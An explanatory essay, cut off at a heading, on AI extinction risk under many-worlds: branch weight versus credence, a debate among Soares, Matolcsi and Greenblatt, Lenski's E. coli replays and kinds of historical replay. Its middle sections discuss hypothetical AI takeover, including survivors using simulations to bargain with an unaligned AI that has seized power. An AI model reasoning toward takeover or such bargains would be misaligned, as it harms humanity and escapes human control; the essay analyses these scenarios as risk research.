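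Of the four, a ban depends most on chance events. It might follow from an election, or from an accident that frightens people into agreement. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city in 2030. Safety technology stops it, so nobody demands a ban, and in 2040 a more powerful system destroys humanity. In a branch where the technology failed, the loss of the city might have led to a ban that saved everyone else. If a quantum event determined whether the technology worked, it would also determine whether humanity survived.

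But a contingent event can still turn out the same way in nearly every branch, as a landslide election does. Each developer gains from building powerful AI while everyone bears the risk, and Cappelen and colleagues think this makes a ban hard to achieve even if the developers agree about the danger. If the pressure to build is strong enough, a ban might fail in almost all branches, even if those branches differ greatly in who is in office and what accidents have happened.

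To estimate P(doom), Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to four biased coins. Humanity tosses them in turn and survives if any lands heads. One of their imaginary forecasters, the "alignment fan", gives a technical plateau a 10 percent chance, a ban 20 percent, alignment 50 percent and oversight 40 percent, in each case supposing that the earlier ones have failed. P(doom) is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

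and the credence in survival is 0.784.

The comparison suggests that all four coins are still to be tossed, but some may have landed already, with nobody able to see them. For a rough calculation, suppose that the technical plateau and alignment are settled, that bans and oversight vary between branches with weights equal to the forecaster's percentages, and that the four are independent. There is a probability of 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55 that at least one of the settled facts is favorable, which makes W equal to 1. Otherwise survival depends on a ban or oversight, and W is 1 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.52. The average is

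(0.55 × 1) + (0.45 × 0.52) = 0.784

as it should be, and the correlation across branches is about 0.34. If all four stories varied independently between branches, W would be 0.784 for certain and the correlation would be 0. If all four were settled, W would be 1 or 0 and the correlation would be 1. P(doom) is 21.6 percent in all three cases, so it can't tell us which one the forecaster has in mind.

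The assumption of independence is doubtful. If alignment is hard, frightening accidents are more likely, and perhaps a ban is too. This would make the settled facts less decisive, because a ban would be more likely when survival depended on one.

### A delay of two or three days

Events that differ between branches matter here only if they affect survival. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first main stage of training) by at least six weeks. He might well have decided otherwise in some branches that split from ours a year or two earlier. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days,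 because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the decision went this way in half the branches by weight, and that three extra days raised the surviving weight among them from 10 percent to 10.1 percent. Averaged over all the branches, W would rise from 0.1000 to 0.1005. People would survive in nearly the same share of branches whichever decision Anthropic made. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and three days is about a six-hundredth of five years. The three-day estimate covers only when capabilities arrive, so it would leave out indirect effects, such as another company following Anthropic's example.

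Other decisions might matter more. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

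Whether 37 days would save anyone depends partly on how hard alignment is. If researchers were going to finish a workable method a month too late, the wait would give them enough time, but if they needed another thirty years, it would make almost no difference in any branch. Settled facts like the difficulty of alignment therefore help determine how much contingent facts like the wait matter.

Lifland describes the estimated effects of a 60- to 90-day wait as medians of wide distributions. Much of that width presumably comes from not knowing how quickly AI can speed up its own development, and that speed may be nearly the same in every branch. A forecast that ranges from one month to ten therefore does not imply that the delay will be one month in some branches and ten in others.

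### If there is only one world

The same reasoning works if other branches don't exist. In collapse theories, the Born rule gives physical chances instead of branch weights. Let C be the physical chance, as of today, that humanity survives. A forecaster who doesn't know C should again take an average, so p = E[C]. The correlation becomes Var(C)/(p(1 − p)), and is now between survival in two imaginary histories that start from today's physical state and unfold independently. C is 0 or 1 if survival depends on an unknown digit of pi, and 0.10 if it depends on a ten-way quantum device.

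Lewis's coin shows the same thing without quantum theory. The person who was unsure of its bias had a credence in heads of 0.62. Given how they divided their belief among the three possible biases, the variance of the chance of heads is about 0.036, and dividing by 0.62 × 0.38 gives a correlation of 0.15 between one toss and another. If the first toss lands heads, the person should raise their credence in heads on the second to about 0.68, because each toss gives a little information about the coin's fixed bias.

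Pilot-wave theory is harder to fit in, because the particles' positions and the wave that guides them determine everything that follows. Strictly, C is then 0 or 1. But nobody can learn the positions precisely enough to predict quantum results better than the Born rule does. A forecaster can therefore use the Born rule's probability in place of C, and can still distinguish outcomes that depend on the positions' unknowable details from outcomes that don't. Carroll writes in Quanta Magazine that all the competing interpretations rely on probability in a fundamental way. Albrecht and Phillips say that their argument about the quantum origin of randomness holds under some other interpretations, though not all.

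Suppose, therefore, that someone is unsure whether many-worlds is true, and that their average estimate of the Born-rule probability of survival is 0.10. Their credence in survival should be 0.10 whether that probability is the weight of real branches or the chance of a single future, so becoming convinced of many-worlds would give them no reason to raise that credence.

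## Could the outcome of AI already be fixed in nearly every branch?

Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. He thinks humanity's fate is probably overdetermined, meaning that nearly all the branches that divide from today will end the same way, though nobody knows which way. W would then be very close to 0 or 1. The claim was disputed after Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposed that people in surviving branches could reward AIs for sparing people in doomed ones. The proposal requires the surviving branches to have enough weight, and Soares doubted that they do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, mostly sided with Matolcsi.

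### Paying for people in another branch

Matolcsi supposed that humanity manages to align a powerful AI in some branches and loses control in others. The survivors would run simulations of societies about to build AI, realistic enough that a newly powerful AI couldn't tell whether it was in one. If a simulated AI took over but spared its humans, the survivors would give it ten real planets. In the branches where humanity lost control, the AI would then have a reason to spare people, since it might be in a simulation and would give up only one planet by leaving them the Earth.

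Nothing physical passes between the branches, so the deal appeals only to an AI that cares what happens elsewhere. Take one that wants as many paperclips as possible in all branches, counted by weight. If sparing people costs it c in each doomed branch and the survivors pay g in each surviving one, it comes out ahead when

W × g > (1 − W) × c

W here excludes anyone the payment itself would save. If W is 0.1 and the price is one planet, ten planets are just enough, because 0.1 × 10 = 1 is more than 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If W is 0.01, the survivors would have to pay more than 99 planets.

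The number of simulations doesn't appear in this inequality, and Soares argued that it was irrelevant. Matolcsi agreed that an ideal reasoner wouldn't need many of them, but thought the first AI to take over might not reason ideally. Soares had misread the offer as asking the AI to hand over the whole universe. When Greenblatt corrected him, he accepted that a request for one planet could be worth granting. Habryka, of LessWrong, called such trade a multiplier on success, since it can spread the survivors' wealth across other branches but achieves nothing if there are hardly any survivors.

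### What 2⁻⁷⁵ stood for

A reader had suggested payments of this kind two years earlier, and Soares had answered with a rough calculation. If victory requires 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to all turn out in humanity's favor, the branches where humanity wins have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². Survivors who gave up all the matter in their universe would then struggle to buy a single star for humans in the branches that lost. The calculation implies that a civilization could reach about 4 × 10²² stars.

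Matolcsi read the number as an estimate of humanity's chances and said he didn't believe they were that low. Soares explained that it was only the price of a star, and that the 75 did not come from any attempt to estimate survival. He also guessed that if a population comes nowhere near solving alignment, the branches in which those same people survive have far less weight than 2⁻⁷⁵. That guess applies only if we are doomed, so someone who doesn't know whether we are can't use it as an estimate of W.

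Sparing humanity might also require an AI to give up much more than a star. An AI in a hurry might want to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, and working around the inhabitants would slow it down. Delay matters because galaxies are receding out of reach and rival civilizations may be expanding. Matolcsi estimated that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of everything it could otherwise reach. The table uses that upper figure to show what survivors could get in exchange for everything they had.

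| Surviving weight | Stars they could offer per doomed branch | Delay they could pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 1 year |
| 1 in 10 billion | 4 × 10¹² | 4 days |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 4 × 10⁹ | 5 minutes |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | 1 | Less than a millionth of a second |

If delay only lost us the galaxies that recede out of reach, the loss would be about one part in 5 billion per year, and each delay in the table would be fifty times longer. With either rate of loss, the trade could fail at weights trillions of times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵.

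### Overdetermined, but which way?

Soares used the speed of light to illustrate the difference between credence and branch weight. We might think there is more than a one-in-a-billion chance that something can travel faster than light, but we don't conclude that one in every billion photons does.

His simple example was whether alignment is easy enough for civilization to bumble its way through, which is already settled even though we don't know the answer. He said we also don't know how readily the public responds to argument, or how sensibly governments would act if opinion shifted, and he suspected that these too would be much the same across branches. He said it would not shock him if one outcome outweighed the other by a factor of 2⁷⁵, which would mean only that humanity had been more than "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm" away from the opposite result.

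Matolcsi accepted the distinction between ignorance and branch weight, but found a factor of 2⁷⁵ hard to believe over a period as long as five years. In that time, a nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt the production of advanced chips, or El Salvador's president might hear a good pitch for genetically enhanced babies and legalize the experiments. If such an attack happened in a thousandth of the branches by weight (an invented number), W could be below 2⁻⁷⁵ only if humanity died out in all but about one part in 4 × 10¹⁹ of those branches, and in nearly all the branches with any other chance event that could save it.

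Soares's rule of thumb was that luck would have to supply about as many bits as people still lack for specifying a friendly AI. If researchers were missing 1,000 bits, they would guess them all correctly only in branches with a weight of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But lucky events could also delay AI or frighten governments into a ban, which would probably take far fewer bits. Matolcsi therefore seems right that 2⁻⁷⁵ is too extreme for a period of several years. This does not refute the claim of overdetermination, because even if W were a trillion times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵, it would be only about 1 in 40 billion.

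### One researcher's existence

Greenblatt tried to set a lower bound on W by considering Soares's effect on AI risk. He guessed that Soares was 35, and supposed that if Soares had never existed, the probability of an AI takeover would be higher by 1 in 10 billion. If the effect were far smaller, Soares might have reason to do something else. His existence depended on a bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago. One random bit can therefore change the risk by at least 1 in 10 billion, or about 2⁻³³, which is trillions of times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵. Greenblatt reasoned that 75 bits could change it by more.

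For branches that divided only ten years ago, he imagined that perhaps ten bits could keep Soares from catching an illness and give him one more week of work. A week is about a thousandth of a 20-year career, which makes the effect about 1 in 10 trillion. But branches in which ten particular bits have the required values have only about a thousandth of the total weight, so the extra week would add about 10⁻¹⁶ to W. That is still millions of times larger than 2⁻⁷⁵.

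Greenblatt admitted that the argument was messy, because he had averaged over settled facts that would make Soares's work very useful or nearly useless. This is a serious gap. Suppose a forecaster gives 14 percent credence to W being close to 1 and 85 percent to its being below 2⁻⁷⁵, with one researcher making no real difference in either case. The last 1 percent goes to a close contest in which one career raises W by 1 in 100 million. On average, the career lowers the risk by

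0.01 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is exactly Greenblatt's 1 in 10 billion. Yet the forecaster still thinks W is probably below 2⁻⁷⁵. The argument puts a floor under the average of W, and that average was already high. Greenblatt took Soares to put the chance of a takeover at around 85 percent, which would make it about 0.15.

The floor would also do little to help the payment scheme because, as Greenblatt noted, survivors with one part in 10 billion of the branch weight would be in a poor position to trade.

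### Is it worth trying?

Matolcsi drew a different conclusion from the same kind of reasoning. If the quantum events of the past 50 years changed the probability of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, and one of them caused Soares to be born instead of a less able sibling, then his life's work can't have made more difference than that. Soares would then do more good by buying malaria bed nets, for which people can estimate the years of life saved.

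Soares replied that the figure was much more plausible for branches that had divided within the past few years than for those that had divided decades ago, when different people could still have been born. Matolcsi then made a version of the argument for a single year. Some important researchers fall ill, die or are caught up in scandals in some branches but not in others. He estimated that a branch luckier than 90 percent of the rest would contain about a hundredth of a year more of work like Soares's than a typical branch. If W were 2⁻⁷⁵, the chance of success even in the luckiest tenth of branches could be no higher than about 2⁻⁷². A hundredth of a year's work would therefore add less than that to the chance of success, and Matolcsi estimated that a full year would add no more than 2⁻⁶², or about 1 in 5 quintillion. He allowed that this could still justify the work, given how much is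 at stake, but thought that if W were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, malaria would be the better cause.

Soares questioned why it would matter how far the outcome is already determined. Someone in a fully deterministic universe who didn't know whether their world would survive would have no reason to give up just because the answer was already fixed, since people's decisions are among the causes that fix it.

If engineers repair a dam every spring in nearly every branch, the town below stays dry in nearly every branch, even though chance may keep one of them at home for a day. The repairs still matter, because the town would flood if they stopped. The outcome of AI could likewise be good in nearly every branch because people work to make it good in nearly every branch. Matolcsi's method measures effort by how much chance changes it, so it leaves out effort that people make almost everywhere. His objection still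 has force for one person deciding whether to join, since the dam would probably hold without any single engineer. Another participant compared that decision to voting, where many people together can change a result that none of them could change alone.

The dam example is not reassuring if W is close to 0, because people are already working on the problem and the work is failing. Soares granted that his choices are meaningful because of the worlds where survival depends on them, and he considered some such worlds plausible. This answers most of Matolcsi's objection. The forecaster with 85 percent credence in near-certain doom can work for the sake of the 1 percent, just as a doctor can treat a patient who probably has an incurable disease but may have a curable one.

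### Decades, years or minutes

Much of the disagreement came from the choice of branch point. Soares had written of events "at the last minute", meaning whatever moment Matolcsi thought relevant, but Matolcsi took him to mean the last 60 seconds. When they sorted this out, Soares gave different answers for different dates, in each case assuming that Earth is doomed on its present course.

| Branch point | Would 75 lucky quantum events be enough to save humanity? |
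|---|---|
| About 50 years before the exchange | Very likely |
| The time of the exchange, in 2024 | Probably not, though he had not thought about it in detail and was open to argument |
| The final moments, with the AI's self-replicating factories already audible | Very likely not |

Over fifty years, quantum events can change who the researchers and politicians are without changing the hard problem they face. Soares wondered how much luck it would have taken in the 1880s to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science.

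As in Lewis's labyrinth, W at an early branch point is a weighted average of its values at later ones. People with almost no chance of survival in 2024 could therefore be on a bad branch of a history that had much better prospects in 1974. Matolcsi had argued in his original post that the relevant starting point might be 200 years ago, because survivors in any roughly similar civilization could make the offer. Soares was more pessimistic. He doubted that, if our civilization fails, humanity survives in even 1 percent of the branches that have split off over the past 12,000 years.

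An early branch point includes more survivors, but they have less in common with the people who need saving. Soares had watched a friend lose a quantum coin toss for a treat and mourn that some other person would get to eat it. If people feel so distant from a self who split off a moment ago, they may not give up much for strangers whose history divided from theirs in the 19th century. Greenblatt thought this worry was overstated for branches that had been separate for 35 years. Many people over 50 would exist in both branches and would care about the other versions of themselves and their children, so he guessed that they would reduce what they were willing to give by less than a factor of ten.

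Soares also pointed out that distant survivors would have a great many doomed populations to rescue. Matolcsi answered that there would also be more survivors to share the work, so only the ratio of doomed populations to survivors matters. He is right, and the inequality for the trade already accounts for this, because W and 1 − W are both measured from the same branch point.

### Which doomed branches are real?

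Survivors can't look into other branches to see who died there, and Soares thought this would make them waste most of what they spent. Suppose that one branch in a billion resembles dath ilan, the fictional civilization that is good at alignment, and the rest resemble Earth. If the people of dath ilan had a list of the billion doomed Earths, they could toss 30 quantum coins to pick one and spend a millionth of their resources on it. Different branches of dath ilan would pick different Earths, so every Earth would get something.

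But the survivors have no list of the real victims, so they would have to imagine histories that might have happened, and most of those would have almost no weight in the real quantum state. Soares compared the real branches to thin, wiggly curves on a disk, which are hard to hit by picking a point at random. Each bit of uncertainty that the survivors can't remove halves the share of their payment that goes to real victims. If one branch in a billion survives (about 2⁻³⁰) and 50 bits of uncertainty remain, the effective weight is 2⁻⁸⁰, too little to buy a star. Soares thought that 1,000 bits might easily remain, in which case the survivors could buy practically nothing.

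Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant. Suppose humanity keeps control in half the branches, and the survivors in each of those run two simulations of an AI takeover. For every AI that really takes over, there are two simulated ones, so a young AI that knows only this should think it has a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation. It may also know the strength of gravity and its creator's name, but it can't tell whether such details come from real history or from a simulator's imagination, so they shouldn't change its estimate. The survivors don't need to have copied any real doomed branch.

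The two agreed to bet $100 on a related point and let judges decide. While they were working out the terms, Soares changed his mind. He now accepted that simulations take place inside real branches with plenty of weight, and that survivors might not have to invent anyone. They could wait until real aliens in their own universe were about to build a dangerous AI, and make the offer to that AI. In a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he called his argument about picking out real branches "straightforwardly incorrect".

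Soares later took some of this back. A commenter, dxu, argued that most invented histories would match no real branch, so a perfect reasoner could notice that its surroundings were too realistic to be one of them. Soares agreed that a superintelligence might be hard to fool, and that survivors would have much less to bargain with if they couldn't fool it. He thought this hardly mattered, because survivors could still use real aliens. To him, the whole scheme amounted to the possibility that an AI would keep copies of people's minds and sell them to aliens it met, who might or might not treat them kindly.

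### A pool of civilizations

Greenblatt had meanwhile proposed a form of insurance. In his example, three inhabited planets each have an independent 50 percent chance of losing control to AI. Before anyone knows which will lose it, all three agree that any planet that keeps control will spend up to a thousandth of its resources on saving the others. The chance that at least one keeps control is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, and in that case nobody dies. Greenblatt had first suggested that evolved species in general might use resources to save one another. He conceded to Soares that the case for saving one's own species, or one much like it, was clearer, and offered the insurance argument as a way to extend that case.

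Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker who tries to join an insurance pool with a tumor already in his throat. He argued that competent civilizations would think a little longer, see that they were unlikely to need the insurance, and stay out. Greenblatt replied that people can also buy insurance at the age of ten, before they start smoking. He also thought the pool didn't need exceptionally competent members. Even if it contained only civilizations whose prospects looked about as poor as ours, and alignment turned out to be quite hard, more than 0.1 percent of them should still win, which would be enough to save the rest.

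That estimate depends on how closely the members' fates are linked. If alignment is beyond any civilization like ours, all of them fail together and none can help the others. Soares thought there was a decent chance of this. Greenblatt eventually agreed that kindness was more likely than trade to save anyone. He guessed that insurance had a 35 percent chance of mattering on his own view of the risk, and 20 percent on Soares's, provided that kindness had not already achieved most of what insurance could.

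## What would replaying history a hundred times show?

Some people who say "we survive in 10 percent of worlds" mean that we would survive AI in 10 percent of reruns of history. Nobody can rerun history, but biologists have long argued about whether evolution would repeat itself, and they have tested the idea on bacteria. Whether it repeats depends on what stays the same from run to run and on when the replay starts, and so does a survival figure for AI.

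### The tape of life

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the question famous in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, about the Cambrian fossils of the Burgess Shale in British Columbia. Most of the animals found there left no descendants, but one of them, Pikaia, may have been an ancestor of every animal with a backbone. Gould suspected that luck had decided which animals survived. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to that period and replaying it, and expected a very different living world. In a passage quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life*, he called the chance of anything like human intelligence in the replay "vanishingly small".

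Simon Conway Morris, who studied the same fossils, thinks a replay would look much like the original. His main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. In *Evolution*, for example, he points out that bacteria and archaea, two major groups of microbes, independently evolved a rotating motor for swimming. He concludes that evolution can take many routes to a limited set of outcomes.

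Lizards called anoles are evidence for his view. On each of the largest Caribbean islands, some anoles live on twigs and have short legs, while others run along the ground and have long ones. A twig anole's closest relatives are usually other kinds of anole on the same island, so the short-legged form must have evolved several times. But convergence has limits. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) compares woodpeckers with the aye-aye, a lemur that also digs grubs out of dead wood. The two evolved different tools for this because birds have no fingers and primates have no beaks.

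The philosopher John Beatty noticed in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) that Gould had treated two ideas as one. The first is that the same start can lead to different ends. The second is that different starts lead to different ends. This isn't true of a marble in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim, so you can't tell from its final position where it began. Gould thought it was true of evolution. Neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales still have small remnants of a pelvis because their ancestors walked.

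Gould wrote in one place of replaying from an identical starting point and in another of altering an early event "ever so slightly". Blount and colleagues think he mostly meant the altered version. Beatty disagrees in a later essay, also called *Replaying Life's Tape*. He cites Gould's description of his "key experiment", which supports his reading because it begins with all the Burgess animals still alive and asks whether the same ones would survive again. The difference matters because an identical start can lead to a different end only if some events happen by chance. If the present completely determines a single future, a replay can turn out differently only if the starting point is changed.

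### Twelve flasks

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski put genetically near-identical *E. coli* bacteria into twelve flasks of broth containing a little glucose. Every day since, apart from a few pauses, researchers have moved 1 percent of each population into fresh broth. Every 500 generations, or about 75 days, they freeze samples that they can later revive. Barrick (2025) reports in *Return of the coli* that the researchers had just frozen the samples for generation 82,500.

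The twelve populations have evolved alike in many ways. All of them grow faster on glucose than their ancestor did and have larger cells. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), the bacteria now start growing as soon as they reach fresh broth, while the ancestor took about an hour. But only half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, and although the same genes often changed, the exact mutations were rarely the same.

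In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one flask turned unusually cloudy. Its bacteria had begun to eat citrate, which had been in the broth from the start to help them take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't eat citrate when oxygen is present. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) notes that no other citrate eaters had arisen in the experiment about 20 years later.

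One success in twelve is a weak basis for predicting what would happen in a hundred, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 38 percent. The twelve flasks began alike in their genes, but their molecules were in different places, so the experiment can't show whether the populations diverged through pure chance or through tiny differences at the start.

### Replays from the freezer

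Zachary Blount, then a graduate student in Lenski's laboratory, considered two explanations for the cloudy flask. One was a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time. The other was that earlier mutations in that population had made citrate use more likely to evolve. In that case, citrate use should evolve more often in replays that start after those mutations.

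Blount revived frozen bacteria from many points in the population's history and ran three sets of replays. In one, 72 populations evolved for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, he spread huge numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the only food and waited for 45 or 59 days. He tested more than 40 trillion cells over nearly three years and saw citrate use evolve 17 times, as he recounts in *Replaying Evolution* (American Scientist, 2017).

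| Where the replay started | Replays | Citrate use evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor to generation 15,000 | 852 | 0 |
| Generations 20,000 to 30,000 | 1,380 | 4 |
| Generations 30,500 to 32,500 | 980 | 13 |

The table combines three sets with different designs, so its percentages mean little, but in each set successes were more common from later starts. Chance could have produced this pattern about 8 percent of the time in the largest set alone, and less than 0.01 percent of the time in the three sets combined.

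Later work identified some of the preparatory mutations. The bacteria had been leaking acetate, a waste product of glucose, and some cells had evolved to live on it. Cells process citrate through the same chemical pathway as acetate, so these cells could use citrate once a further mutation let them take it in. Without the last of the acetate mutations, taking in citrate would have harmed them.

Critics have questioned how rare the ability to eat citrate is. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* describes experiments in which other scientists changed some of the conditions and got citrate eaters sooner. Blount and colleagues reply that finding such bacteria took long and intense selection, unlike anything in Lenski's flasks. Both results can be right, because how often a trait evolves depends on the conditions the experimenters hold fixed.

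### How repeatable is evolution?

Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species. Populations that started the same usually improved in similar ways, but their genes differed more than their overall performance did. Populations that started out different sometimes ended up alike. In one experiment, researchers took bacteria from each of Lenski's flasks after 2,000 generations and fed them a different sugar, maltose. At first some grew far better than others, but after another 1,000 generations most of that difference had disappeared. However, the longer populations have evolved apart, the less completely selection seems to make them alike again.

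Later research has found a similar mixture. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports that starving populations adapted in very similar ways, but whether a mutation helped often depended on which mutations came before it.

These results make both extreme positions hard to defend, but they don't show how repeatable the outcome of AI would be. Survival might be as repeatable as faster growth on glucose, which evolved in all twelve flasks, or as rare as citrate use, which evolved in only one. Blount and colleagues also warn that human history has no clear counterpart to natural selection, which makes evolution repeat itself. Competition between AI companies may push history in one direction, but we can't rerun history to check.

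### Three ways to replay the history of AI

An exact replay restores the world to its physical state this morning, down to the last particle, and lets it run. If the laws of physics involve chance, the share of runs in which humanity survives will approach the physical chance of survival. If the laws allow only one outcome, as in pilot-wave theory, all hundred runs will be identical, so humanity will survive in all of them or none.

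In many-worlds, the Schrödinger equation is deterministic, so every rerun of the whole universe would produce the same branches with the same weights. To get a count of surviving runs between 0 and 100, you would have to follow one branch in each run, picked with a probability equal to its weight. The share of runs with survivors would then approach W, the surviving weight, as the number of runs grew.

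A disturbed replay starts each run from a slightly different state. The share of runs in which humanity survives depends on what is changed and by how much, so a speaker who means this kind of replay needs to specify both. If physics involves chance, moving a few air molecules would make little difference to that share, because quantum events soon disturb the air anyway. The same change would matter much more if physics allows only one outcome, because without it every run would be identical. A larger disturbance, such as changing a few votes in a legislature, could alter the share in either case.

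A redrawn replay keeps only what the speaker knows and draws everything else again for each run, with probabilities that match the speaker's credences. Even settled facts can differ between runs if the speaker doesn't know them, so alignment may be easy in one run and nearly impossible in the next. The share of runs with survivors will approach the speaker's credence in survival, because the draw is based on the speaker's credences. Such a replay can help people work out what their opinions imply, but it gives them no new information about the world.

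### One person, three figures

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the major powers adopted an AI treaty last night by a single vote. Cara has an 80 percent credence that alignment is hard and a 20 percent credence that it is easy. She puts humanity's chance of survival with the treaty at 10 percent if alignment is hard and 90 percent if it is easy. Without the treaty, she puts the chances at 2 percent and 70 percent. In the disturbed replay, small changes to yesterday's events make the vote fail in half the runs.

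| Replay | What differs between runs | Survivals in 100 if alignment is hard | Survivals in 100 if it is easy | Cara's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, from this morning | Chance events from now on | 10 | 90 | "Probably about 10" |
| Disturbed | Chance events and last night's vote | 6 | 80 | "Probably about 6" |
| Redrawn | Chance events and how hard alignment is | – | – | "About 26" |

The 26 survivals consist of 8 from the about 80 runs in which alignment is hard and 18 from the 20 in which it is easy. Cara's beliefs did not change between her answers.

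A hundred exact replays would almost never give 26 survivals. If alignment is hard, the probability of 26 or more is about four in a million, and if it is easy, a total as low as 26 is even less likely. Cara should still use 26 percent for betting on the one future she will see, because it is the average of the two possible results of the exact replay:

(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 90) = 26

The same average for the disturbed replay is about 21. It is lower because that replay leaves out Cara's knowledge that the treaty passed. So how things would usually go in slightly different histories is a different question from how likely we are to survive in this one.

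If Cara became convinced that physics allows only one outcome, she would have to change her answer about the exact replay to "probably none", with 26 percent credence in "all 100". Her answer about the redrawn replay would still be 26.

### Where to press play

The start date matters for AI as it did for the bacteria. If Cara's exact replay began a week before the vote, when the treaty had an even chance of passing, she would expect about 6 survivals instead of 10. She expects the same number from her disturbed replay, since the vote can go either way in both. If the replay began in 1950, different people would be running the companies and governments, but alignment would be just as hard.

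Changing the start date can also show which events mattered. Blount gives the example of Giuseppe Zangara, who shot at Franklin Roosevelt in February 1933 and missed because a woman jostled the bench she and Zangara were standing on. A historian with a time machine could test whether the Allies' victory in the Second World War depended on Roosevelt's survival by watching many replays that started before the shooting and many that started after it. If the Allies won far more often in the replays that started after it, his survival probably helped them win. Blount's replays worked the same way, and they showed that something important had happened to the bacteria by generation 20,000.

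The chance of an outcome can also fall before it rises. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why citrate use took so long to evolve. According to Blount and colleagues' account of this work, the ability would have helped the original bacteria slightly, but it became harmful as they adapted to glucose. It was slightly helpful again only after further mutations. Humanity's chances could likewise be worse today than in 1990 and better again in 2030, so a survival figure for one start date is a poor guide to the figure for another.

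The start date matters less in a redrawn replay, as long as the speaker keeps everything they know about events up to today. Cara would still get 26 if she started from 1950 and kept only the runs that match the history she knows.

### Which replay does a forecast need?

Some claims about AI specify when the replay starts. Nate Soares's answers about whether 75 lucky quantum events could save a doomed humanity depended on when the luck began. His answers are about exact replays, in which the laws of physics and the difficulty of alignment stay the same and only chance events differ. Thomas Kwa and Oliver Habryka's dispute over the 2028 election also needs an exact replay, starting in 2024, because their imagined observer knows everything about the present, which leaves no unknown facts about it to vary between replays.

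The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's pause delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The estimate compares a history with the pause to one without it. This is closest to a disturbed replay in which a single decision is changed, and it is also like Gould's altered version of the tape. The estimate can be right even if physics allows only one outcome, because the modelers change the decision themselves.

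When *My AI Opinions* predicts that something will happen "in most timelines", the replay has to be a redrawn one, because the prediction expresses the writer's uncertainty, partly about facts that may be the same in every branch. Evan Hubinger's odds of extinction would also need a redrawn replay if someone restated them as "more than one run in ten".

The claim that the fictional dath ilan would solve alignment "in 97% of worlds" could refer to either an exact or a redrawn replay. In an exact replay, alignment is equally hard every time, and dath ilan fails in 3% of runs because of bad luck. In a redrawn replay, the difficulty can vary, and the failures could all be worlds where alignment is too hard for any civilization, however lucky.

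## Is a surviving branch guaranteed, and should that change what anyone expects?

If many-worlds is true, humanity almost certainly survives AI in some future branch, however poor its prospects. Some people take comfort from this. A few conclude that they will personally live through any catastrophe, because they can only find themselves in a branch where they are alive. Both groups give more importance to a branch's existence than to its weight.

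### Existence is cheap

The amplitude of an outcome that physics allows is almost never exactly zero, so we learn very little from knowing that W is above zero. Mallah (2009) notes in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* that many-worlds implies some slight amplitude for a human brain existing even shortly after the Big Bang.

The LessWrong thread *what to read on the informal multi world model* describes a well-protected computer that fails with a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. If many-worlds is true, branches with the failure exist, but nobody should plan for them. Even if the failure would cost a bank a trillion trillion dollars, preventing it would be worth only 10⁻²³⁷⁶ dollars. A commenter on *Looking for answers about quantum immortality* takes the same view of the possibility that quantum tunneling will turn the furniture into a hungry tiger. This could also happen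 in a world with one history, where people rightly ignore it.

If W were 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰, "some of us survive" would be true but worthless in practice. Survivors that rare would not even have enough to offer in exchange for anyone else's rescue. *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* adds that because so many branches already exist, deliberately creating more would almost never make the difference between one surviving branch and none.

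A 99 percent credence in annihilation does not guarantee survivors in 1 percent of worlds. Suppose a forecaster is 99 percent sure that alignment is too hard for us, in which case W is 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰, and gives a 1 percent chance that it is so easy that W is 1. The forecaster's credence in survival is 1 percent. Survivors exist in either case, but the forecaster is 99 percent sure that they have far less than 1 percent of the weight.

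### The argument for quantum immortality

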